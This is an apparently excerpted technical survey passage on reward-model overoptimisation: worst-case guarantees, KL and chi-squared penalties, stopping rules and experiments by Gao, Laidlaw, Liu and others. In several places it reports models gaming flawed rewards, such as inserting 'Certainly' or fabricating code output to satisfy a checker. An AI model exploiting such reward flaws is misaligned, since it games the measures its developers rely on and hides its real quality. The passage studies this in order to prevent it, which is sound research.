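The gain in gold reward is the average of aR over the base policy. The part along the proxy contributes rm. Because S and U are uncorrelated, the rest contributes √(1 − r²) times the average of wU. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at least −√(χ² − m²), so the gain is at least rm − √(1 − r²)√(χ² − m²). The gain equals this bound when U is proportional to −w, so r, m and χ² alone cannot guarantee a larger gain.

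Laidlaw and colleagues also use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but they apply it to the policy's whole change, including the part along the proxy. The correlation already determines how that part affects the gold reward. In the four-answer example, the policy moves exactly along the proxy, so w is zero and the gain is known exactly. The tighter formula gives the actual gain of 0.5, while Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees only about 0.29.

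The two guarantees nevertheless reach zero at the same policies, where m = √(1 − r²)√χ². Liu and colleagues can promise a larger improvement than Laidlaw and colleagues, but they cannot promise an improvement for any additional policy. Their objective, divided by r, is

m − (√(1 − r²)/r) √(χ² − m²)

The newer penalty's coefficient is 0.75 when r is 0.8 and 2.29 when r is 0.4, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. The older coefficient never exceeds σproxy. The newer coefficient thus rises much more sharply as the proxy weakens, but its penalty applies only to movement that the proxy reward doesn't account for.

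### How far to go with a normal proxy

Suppose that proxy rewards under the base policy follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads, if it fully succeeds, to a policy that multiplies the probability of each answer by a number proportional to e^(tS). The tilt t is the optimisation strength, and it equals σproxy/β on the proxy's original scale. The tilt moves the whole bell curve up by t, so m = t, and χ² works out at e^(t²) − 1. The guaranteed gain, in standard deviations of the gold reward, is therefore

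rt − √(1 − r²) √(e^(t²) − 1 − t²)

The benefit rises steadily with t, while the possible harm starts slowly and then grows very fast.

| Correlation r | Tilt with the largest guarantee | Guaranteed gain there | Tilt at which the guarantee reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.34 |

The best tilt is smaller when the correlation is lower, just as the best piece rate was smaller when alignment was lower. The best β is about 1.3σproxy at a correlation of 0.8 and about 3.3σproxy at 0.4. For weak proxies, the best tilt is roughly 0.7r/√(1 − r²), so halving a low correlation about halves the optimisation that the guarantee supports.

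These numbers are very conservative because they assume the worst gold reward that fits the correlation, which rises with the proxy up to a point and then falls ever more steeply. At the best tilt for r = 0.8, the KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.29 nats. If the relationship between the two rewards were linear, the gain would be rt, which rises without limit.

Best-of-n sampling has better guarantees than the exponential tilt. Its χ² divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) if no two answers tie. With the same bell curve and r = 0.8, the guarantee peaks at 0.54 when n is 4 or 5 and falls to zero just above n = 20. With r = 0.4, it peaks at 0.11 when n is 2 and is negative by n = 4.

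Best-of-5 has the advantage because it never makes an answer more than five times as common as before, whereas the tilt has no such limit. When both raise the average proxy reward by 1.16, the tilt's χ² is 2.9, compared with 1.8 for best-of-5. The tilt has the lower KL divergence (0.68 nats compared with 0.81), so a developer who compared them only by KL would choose the policy with the weaker guarantee.

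### A stopping rule based on angles

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached a similar condition through geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point, and all the possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is an arrow pointing in the direction in which average reward rises fastest. They measure the difference between the proxy and gold rewards by the angle θ between their arrows, after removing the part of each arrow that no policy can affect.

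If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's arrow raises both rewards at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where some action's probability has fallen to zero. It can then raise the proxy only by turning along the face, and the new direction may lower the gold reward. Each later turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the gold reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

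Suppose a base policy gives three answers equally often. Their proxy rewards are 2, 1 and −3, and their gold rewards are 1, 2 and −3, so the angle between the two sets of rewards is about 22 degrees. Moving the policy in the direction of the proxy rewards takes probability from the third answer and gives two-thirds of it to the first and one-third to the second. By the time the third answer's probability reaches zero, the average gold reward has risen from 0 to 1.44. After that, the average proxy reward can rise only if the first answer replaces the second, which lowers the average gold reward to 1 once only the first answer is left.

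Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step might lower the gold reward if it adds less than |S| sin θ to the proxy per unit of distance, where |S| is the length of the proxy's arrow and θ is the largest angle that the developer thinks possible. Otherwise the step is safe. A developer should stop before the first unsafe step. The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round. In the example, sin θ is 0.37. The first leg adds |S| per unit of distance, but the leg along the face adds only 0.19|S|, so the developer should stop at the turn.

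This is the same geometry as in the tightest guarantee, where r = cos θ and √(1 − r²) = sin θ. If ψ is the angle between the policy's total change and the proxy, then m/√χ² = cos ψ and the guaranteed gain becomes

σR √χ² cos(θ + ψ)

An improvement is certain while the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees. The stopping rule applies this test to the next step instead of to the total change, so it stops well before the guarantee ends. In the bell-curve example with r = 0.8, and with distances weighted by the base policy, it would stop at a tilt of about 0.76, just before the guarantee peaks at 0.77. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for direct optimisation that penalises movement at right angles to the proxy. The penalty's coefficient is proportional to tan θ, which equals the √(1 − r²)/r of Liu and colleagues.

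A safe rule can give up a lot of gold reward. If the gold rewards in the three-answer example were 2.71, −0.14 and −2.57, their angle to the proxy would be the same, but optimising fully would have raised the average gold reward to 2.71 instead of lowering it to 1. The rule would still have stopped at 1.44. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in gold reward, but on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also offers no protection if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed.

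Karwowski and colleagues remove whatever no policy can change, so their angle avoids the problem of easy and hard prompts that affects a pooled correlation. But the angle ignores how often the base policy takes each action. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B almost half of the time each, and answer C 1 time in 10,000. Both rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B, but C has a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of −3. The correlation is 0.998, while the unweighted angle is 120 degrees, which would suggest that the proxy is worse than useless.

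Each figure applies to a different policy. The proxy is very reliable for choosing between A and B but very misleading for a policy that ends up always giving C. With r at 0.998, λ is about 0.06σproxy and √χ² for always giving C is about 100, which makes the penalty 6. This exceeds the proxy gain of 3, so the developer's objective correctly rejects C.

This protection depends on knowing r accurately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be able to estimate it only roughly, and that nobody has a principled way to choose it. A sample of 1,000 answers from the base policy would miss C about nine times out of ten. In those cases, the developer would see a perfect correlation, set λ to zero, and train a policy that always gives C.

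## How far proxies can be optimised in experiments

Real proxies may tolerate much more optimisation than worst-case guarantees suggest. The simplest test is to optimise a policy against one proxy more and more strongly and record where the gold reward peaks. Researchers also have to vary the proxy to learn whether the peak comes earlier for a worse one, as the economists' rule would suggest.

In their experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues traced the gold reward for proxies of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. They judged each proxy by its validation loss (its error on comparisons held back from training) rather than by r, so their experiments varied r only indirectly.

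### Two curves for the gold reward

As optimisation strength increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The base policy's average gold reward is set to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the positive numbers α and β to the data, separately for the two methods. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit runs out, a decline they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.

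The square root makes sense if proxy rewards follow a bell curve. A tilt of t then has a KL divergence of t²/2, so d is t/√2. If the rewards are linearly related, the gain is rt, which equals √2 × r × d. The best-of-n curve starts along a straight line like this and then bends downwards.

For best-of-n, a small increase in d changes the gold reward at the rate α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at

d = α/(2β)

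where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gold reward is back to the level of the base policy. The curve is the same parabola as in the piece-rate model, where doubling the best rate wiped out the surplus. In that model, though, the surplus fell because effort became too costly, while value itself kept rising. Here the gold reward itself falls.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which a developer reaches by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If β were 0.4, the gain would peak at d = 1.25, which takes only about 12 answers. Doubling β would therefore halve the peak gain but reduce the optimal number of answers by a factor of more than 100, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that number.

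For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. If α/β falls from 3 to 2.5, the KL divergence at the peak falls from about 55 nats to 20. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope would be infinite.

The best-of-n formula was chosen after experiments with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results of a test with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

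### Larger proxies and more data

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while holding the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy, with its smaller β, has a higher peak that lies further from the base policy. This matches the economists' rule, in that a better measure supports stronger optimisation.

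More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or the amount of data they were trained on.

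Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but the gold rewards of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, but the result suggests that the limit on optimisation depended more on the proxy than on the policy.

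### What a KL penalty changes

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one to reinforcement learning, it raised the proxy reward at a given distance from the base policy but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping the training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A penalty that works like early stopping can prevent overoptimisation, but it can't make a given amount of movement more useful. Similarly, changing the piece rate in the vector model only moves the agent along a fixed line.

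KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to produce the same amount of optimisation, and the same amount of overoptimisation. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

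Developers can also replace the proxy as they go, by collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. If they divide a distance d into k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a total of

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Replacing the proxy thus adds βd log k to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues predicted this but did not test it. Their prediction assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up.

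### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward scales roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Suppose the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of n answers scores at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and selecting it takes a KL divergence of about log n. More generally, no policy within a KL divergence of K can raise the expected gold reward by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information about the answers.

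The other limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover at most roughly 2pM relevant answers. The reward of any other answer is a draw from the bell curve, so it is average in expectation. The gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), even if the comparisons identify the best answer perfectly. Aouad and colleagues construct a case where the gain comes within a constant factor of the lower of the two limits.

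They conclude that K should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, this means n can grow roughly in proportion to M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, while a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The assumption that rewards are independent is strong, because it means that a comparison gives no information about any answer outside it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, and p allows for this only crudely. The model also does not explain why the gold reward falls, which requires a proxy with systematic errors. In the case that Aouad and colleagues construct, the proxy reward of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising the proxy harder can never lower the expected gold reward, which levels off instead.

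To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. For every proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached.

With error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in this peak. With noise added so that about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold ranking, the line still explained about 95% or 96%. A line in √M explained between 72% and 80%, and a line in M explained only about half.

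These results strongly support diminishing returns to data, but they support the exact formula less strongly. Each fit used only ten proxies, and for the smallest proxy size log M fitted about as well as √log M. As the number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, √log M rises by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not its position, so the advice to let K grow with log M still rests mainly on theory. The fits also do not measure how far the gold reward falls after the peak. The same formula worked when they reweighted the 8,192 answers to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies.

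### Penalties in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues did train policies, with and without penalties, in five environments. Besides the traffic simulator, these were:

- a pandemic simulator, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost
- a diabetes simulator, where the gold reward measures the patient's health and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin
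- a chatbot, with a large reward model as gold and a small one as proxy
- a grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered

The table gives the median gold reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands. The two KL penalties are the same for the chatbot.

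| | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
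| Trained on gold reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy greatly lowered the gold reward in every environment, although all five proxies were positively correlated with the gold reward under the base policy. With the χ² penalty, the policy did better than the base policy in every environment. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the gold reward in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato environment it did better than the policy trained on the gold reward, which shows that training on the gold reward did not find the best policy there.

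Whether the penalty applied to action probabilities or occupancy measures often mattered more than whether it used KL or χ² divergence. In the diabetes simulator, both occupancy penalties led to large improvements, while the KL penalty on actions left the policy slightly worse than the base policy. For the chatbot, the advantage of χ² over KL was small compared with the variation between runs.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty coefficient for each of these figures by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the highest gold reward. A developer without access to the gold reward could not do this. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients, which would help such a developer.

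Changing the penalty coefficient changes the optimisation strength but not the correlation r. Each environment has its own r, but the environments also differ in other ways, so the results do not show how the best penalty depends on r.

### Changing r in training and in evaluation

Liu and colleagues used the same environments to test the objective based on the tighter guarantee. The developer has to supply a value of r, so the researchers trained policies with assumed values from 0.1 (the heaviest penalty) to 0.9. The table shows the average gold reward for some of these values, with diabetes rewards again in thousands. Rewards are comparable only within a column.

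| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

The most cautious setting, 0.1, produced a worse policy than the base policy in all four environments. A policy can always avoid this by staying identical to the base policy, so the training must have failed to maximise its objective. One likely reason is that the training estimates the penalty with a second network, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly generally made policies more robust.

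They suggest starting with a moderate r, around 0.3 or 0.4, when the true r is unknown. In the table, 0.4 works well for traffic and tomatoes, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulators it produces a policy worse than the base policy.

Liu and colleagues selected the value of r whose policy did best under the worst gold reward consistent with that r. By this standard, their policies usually did much better than those trained with the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues. In traffic, for example, the worst case was still 268 standard deviations below the base policy, but with the older objective it was about 19,600 below. On the actual gold reward, the older objective did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot environments, so the worst case is evidently a poor guide to the gold rewards there.

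Changing the assumed r changes the penalty but not the proxy, so this too tests optimisation strength. Liu and colleagues varied the actual correlation in a separate evaluation, using the traffic and pandemic simulators. For each of several values of r, they sampled 1,000 possible gold rewards with that correlation to the proxy and used them to score policies they had already trained. As r fell, the policies' average scores moved closer together, and each policy's score varied more from one gold reward to another. Because the policies were fixed, this evaluation cannot show how the best optimisation strength changes with r.

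Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who can estimate r from a sample of scored answers compute a confidence interval and use its lower end. If 100 answers give a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 instead of 0.8 raises the coefficient of their penalty from 0.75 to 0.97. This allows for ordinary sampling error, but not for harmful answers too rare to appear in the sample.

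### Accuracy as a forecast of results

Developers more often report a reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the same order as people or the gold reward. If the gold reward and the proxy's error both follow bell curves, and the pairs are random, accuracy depends only on the angle θ whose cosine is r:

accuracy = 1 − θ/180°

An angle of 45 degrees, or a correlation of 0.71, therefore means an accuracy of 75%. A correlation of 0.8 means about 80%, and 0.4 means about 63%.

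Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the optimised policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. This tests proxy quality more clearly than comparing different environments, because only the labels change.

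The outcome was the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, as a share of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. So more accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce very different ones.

Wen and colleagues also tested how well the correlation between proxy and gold scores, measured on five answers per prompt, predicts the outcome. Its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.69 for reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.64 for accuracy on one pair of answers per prompt. Accuracy over all five answers predicted the outcome almost as well, so most of the improvement seems to come from using more answers.

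The most informative test of a proxy compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good answers with middling ones for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning moves the policy further, so the proxy has to be accurate on better answers than the base policy usually gives, and these answers have little effect on r.

Accuracy was an even less reliable guide to overoptimisation. Stronger best-of-n selection hardly ever reduced the gold reward when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels. It noticeably reduced the gold reward for nearly every proxy when 15% of the gold model's training labels were reversed, even though some pairs of proxy and gold models from the two settings had similar accuracy.

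Later benchmarks have had mixed success. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-n results, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results and 0.37 with that by reinforcement learning results. Two older benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

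### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor basis for reinforcement learning. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

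In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five ordinary proxies and an artificial one that ranked every answer exactly as the gold reward did but separated the scores much less. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, so that each reward's variance measured how well it separated the policy's own answers.

The ordinary proxies ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.5 by the bell-curve formula. Yet the gold reward rose faster with these proxies than with the perfectly accurate one. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward.

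After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial proxy was included, and the comparison covers only a handful of reward models. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

This is consistent with the idea that a better-aligned proxy supports stronger optimisation. A perfectly accurate reward with low variance is like a very low piece rate on a perfectly aligned measure, because both give the agent only a weak incentive in the right direction. Razin and colleagues measured progress by training time. They also found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence, and that with long enough training on an imperfect proxy, the gold reward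 levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A less accurate proxy may therefore be better for a short training run and worse for a long one.

Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models and also found that no single reward model was best for every policy. One had the highest variance for every policy and led to the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, so the gold reward did not rise to match. Like r, accuracy and variance depend on which answers the policy tends to give, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can only roughly predict how well a reward model will train it.

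A reward model may also choose the better answer for the wrong reason. For example, one that favours longer answers could still be accurate on familiar ones. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The models' accuracy was only weakly correlated with the quality of the policies trained on them. A score that also took account of whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark.

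## Whether regressional Goodhart is noise or distortion

Regressional Goodhart looks like machine learning's version of the economists' noise. In both cases a measure contains a random error that has nothing to do with true value, and a larger error seems to call for weaker incentives. Even the formulas look alike. In the classic agency model, the best piece rate was

1 / (1 + risk aversion × σ²c″)

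If a proxy equals the gold reward R plus an independent error Z, the best incentive strength is

1 / (1 + Var(Z)/Var(R))

where Var stands for variance. But noise drops out of the first formula when the agent is risk-neutral, and the second contains no risk aversion at all.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose the proxy is S = R + Z, and that R and Z are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero. The covariance of R and S is then Var(R), and the variance of S is Var(R) + Var(Z). Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of a regression of the gold reward on the proxy, so an answer with a proxy reward of s has an expected gold reward of

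s × Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(Z))

With normal distributions, this line is exact at every score because the part of R it leaves unexplained is independent of S. Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately for an error with any distribution, as long as the error stays within narrow limits.

The slope equals r², where r is the proxy-gold correlation. If we measure each reward in its own standard deviations, the slope is r, because the proxy's standard deviation is 1/r times as large as the gold reward's.

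Suppose a developer picks the best of 16 answers using a proxy whose correlation with the gold reward is 0.7. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses in a similar calculation. The chosen answer's proxy reward is therefore about 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its gold reward is only about 1.24 standard deviations above average (0.7 × 1.77). If the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer's proxy reward is 2.52 above average, of which 1.24 is gold reward and the rest is error.

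Hu and Tang tested the same idea on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of problems and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. With 16 problems, the winner's real advantage over the average new version was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several problem-set sizes, the bell-curve formula predicted this share to within 6 percentage points on average. It overestimated the share where a few rewrites performed very badly.

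*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, because a Bayesian estimate already allows for the error. In the example, this means multiplying every proxy reward by 0.49. That corrects the forecast, but it doesn't change which answer has the highest score. The correction affects the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. If a familiar answer scores 2 with a slope of 0.8 and an unusual one scores 3 with a slope of 0.3, their expected gold rewards are 1.6 and 0.9, so the developer should prefer the familiar answer.

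### Errors that exist before the choice

In economists' models, noise arises after the agent has acted. A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its error on that answer exists before best-of-n selects anything. Selection then favours answers whose errors raise their scores, just as the researcher paid for patents favoured easy projects. This can happen without the optimiser distinguishing the error from the rest of the score. Baker's agent likewise needed to know only how strongly the measure would respond to effort.

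By this test, regressional Goodhart is distortion. If the error has the same variance as the gold reward, the slope is ½, r is 0.71 and the angle between the proxy and gold rewards is 45 degrees. The numbers are the same for the Sears mechanic whose measure counted needed and needless repairs alike, and the error here corresponds to the needless repairs.

An error that changes each time an answer is scored can also distort the choice. Suppose a different person rates each of the 16 answers once, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest rating. The raters' moods are random, but they affect the ratings before the developer chooses. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the gold reward, the expected gold reward of the chosen answer is again 1.24.

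More ratings can remove this error. If four people rate each answer independently, averaging their ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises r to 0.89 and the expected gold reward to 1.57. But running a fixed reward model four times does not reduce its error, and averaging different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges were together worth only about two independent votes. If each judge had a correlation of 0.7 with the gold reward, two independent votes would raise the expected gold reward from best-of-16 to 1.43, compared with 1.67 for nine independent votes.

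Reinforcement learning is different because the policy must write an answer before it gets a score. A score that is too high by chance may reinforce a poor answer once, but over many answers the high and low errors cancel out, unless the policy can learn where they occur. The table applies the timing test to both methods.

| Error in the proxy | Best-of-n, one score per answer | Reinforcement learning |
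|---|---|---|
| New at every scoring | Distortion | Noise |
| Fixed for each answer, but with no pattern | Distortion | Noise on new prompts, distortion on prompts that recur |
| Fixed and tied to a feature, such as length | Distortion | Distortion |

### Random and systematic mistakes by a checker

Reinforcement learning with a program that marks answers right or wrong gives a clean example of noise. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. The average reward is then 0.2 for an incorrect answer and 0.8 for a correct one. The difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, or in general to

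J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

The mistakes reduce the measure's scale but leave its direction unchanged, so it is still perfectly aligned. Training maximises average reward, so the policy is risk-neutral and nobody has to compensate it for an uncertain reward. However, the noise means the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic and compared the effects of random and systematic errors in the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. They also made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to working that was mostly sound, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with about 86% with a correct checker. When the word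 was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and accuracy fell below 1%, even though wrong answers containing the word were rare at first. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit the word when the checker accepted it only half of the time.

Random errors are sometimes harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by only about 4 percentage points, while another model collapsed at 30%, which the formula for J does not predict. A KL penalty accounts for part of the damage in some studies. If errors shrink the useful reward to 0.6 times its size and the penalty coefficient stays the same, the penalty becomes 1.67 times as large relative to the useful reward. A developer could offset this by multiplying the reward by 1.67, as an employer would raise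 the piece rate on a measure that responds weakly to effort.

### How a labelling mistake becomes permanent

People's judgements vary, so some of the comparisons used to train a reward model are wrong by chance. Training can turn this noise into fixed errors in the model. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how, using an example with three answers. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have a true reward of 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once.

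Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, the scores that make the data most probable put it infinitely far above the first answer. Real training would stop at a finite score, but the third answer would still rank first, and a policy optimised hard enough would always give that answer. A second comparison would probably have gone the other way, but the policy learns only from the reward model.

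More answers make this worse. If ten answers each face the best one only once, the chance that at least one of them wins by luck is about 96%, and optimisation will select it. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own estimated probabilities during training, so that the model learns from pairs with many comparisons and the rest have little effect. The error would disappear with unlimited comparisons of every pair, as expected of noise.

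Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a related result for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. If some training labels are wrong at random and a classifier reproduces them all, it may still be accurate on ordinary new inputs. But with enough training examples, at least a quarter of inputs have another input close by that the classifier gets wrong. A search for these errors will find them, even though a test of average accuracy can miss them.

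The theorem requires an implausible amount of data, more than 10^784 examples for a standard set of handwritten digits, but experiments with only 50,000 training images from that set show the same weakness. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the way neural networks generalise makes this weakness worse. They also find that people's real labelling mistakes do less harm than the same number of random ones.

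A proxy can have fixed errors even when its training labels have no noise. Gao and colleagues used error-free labels, so their proxies' errors came from limited data and limited model size. Rescoring would not have averaged these errors out.

### No reason to stop without a cost

With independent, bell-shaped errors, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. In the best-of-16 example, moving to 32 answers raises the expected proxy reward from 1.77 to 2.07 standard deviations and the gold reward from 1.24 to 1.45. The gold reward rises by less than the proxy reward, but a developer who stops early still ends up with less gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error cannot by itself explain why their gold rewards eventually fell.

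The economists' rule applies again once optimisation is penalised. If the penalty for moving probability is (κ/2)χ², as in the earlier derivation, the best incentive strength is rσR/σproxy. For a proxy with independent error, this equals Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(Z)), the same fraction by which a high score shrinks to its expected gold reward.

The cost of drawing answers has a similar effect on best-of-n. Suppose drawing and scoring each answer costs the equivalent of 0.02 standard deviations of gold reward. The developer should then draw 22 answers if the proxy is perfect, 16 if r is 0.7 and 9 if r is 0.35. A weaker proxy calls for less optimisation because each further answer adds less gold reward, not because further answers do harm.

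Selection can do harm if the developer already has something better than the average candidate. Hu and Tang found that after the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions. Suppose rewrites are on average 2 points worse than the current version, with a standard deviation of 2 points in their true effects and 4 points in the measurement error. A rewrite then has to score more than 2 × 4²/2² = 8 points better than the current version before its expected true effect is positive. Accepting every apparent gain can make the instructions steadily worse even as each round appears to show progress. In complete runs, however, a more cautious rule of this kind did not beat accepting every apparent gain. Those runs used the same problems in every round, which the formula does not account for.

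### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality combined with a moderate error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no gain in gold reward.

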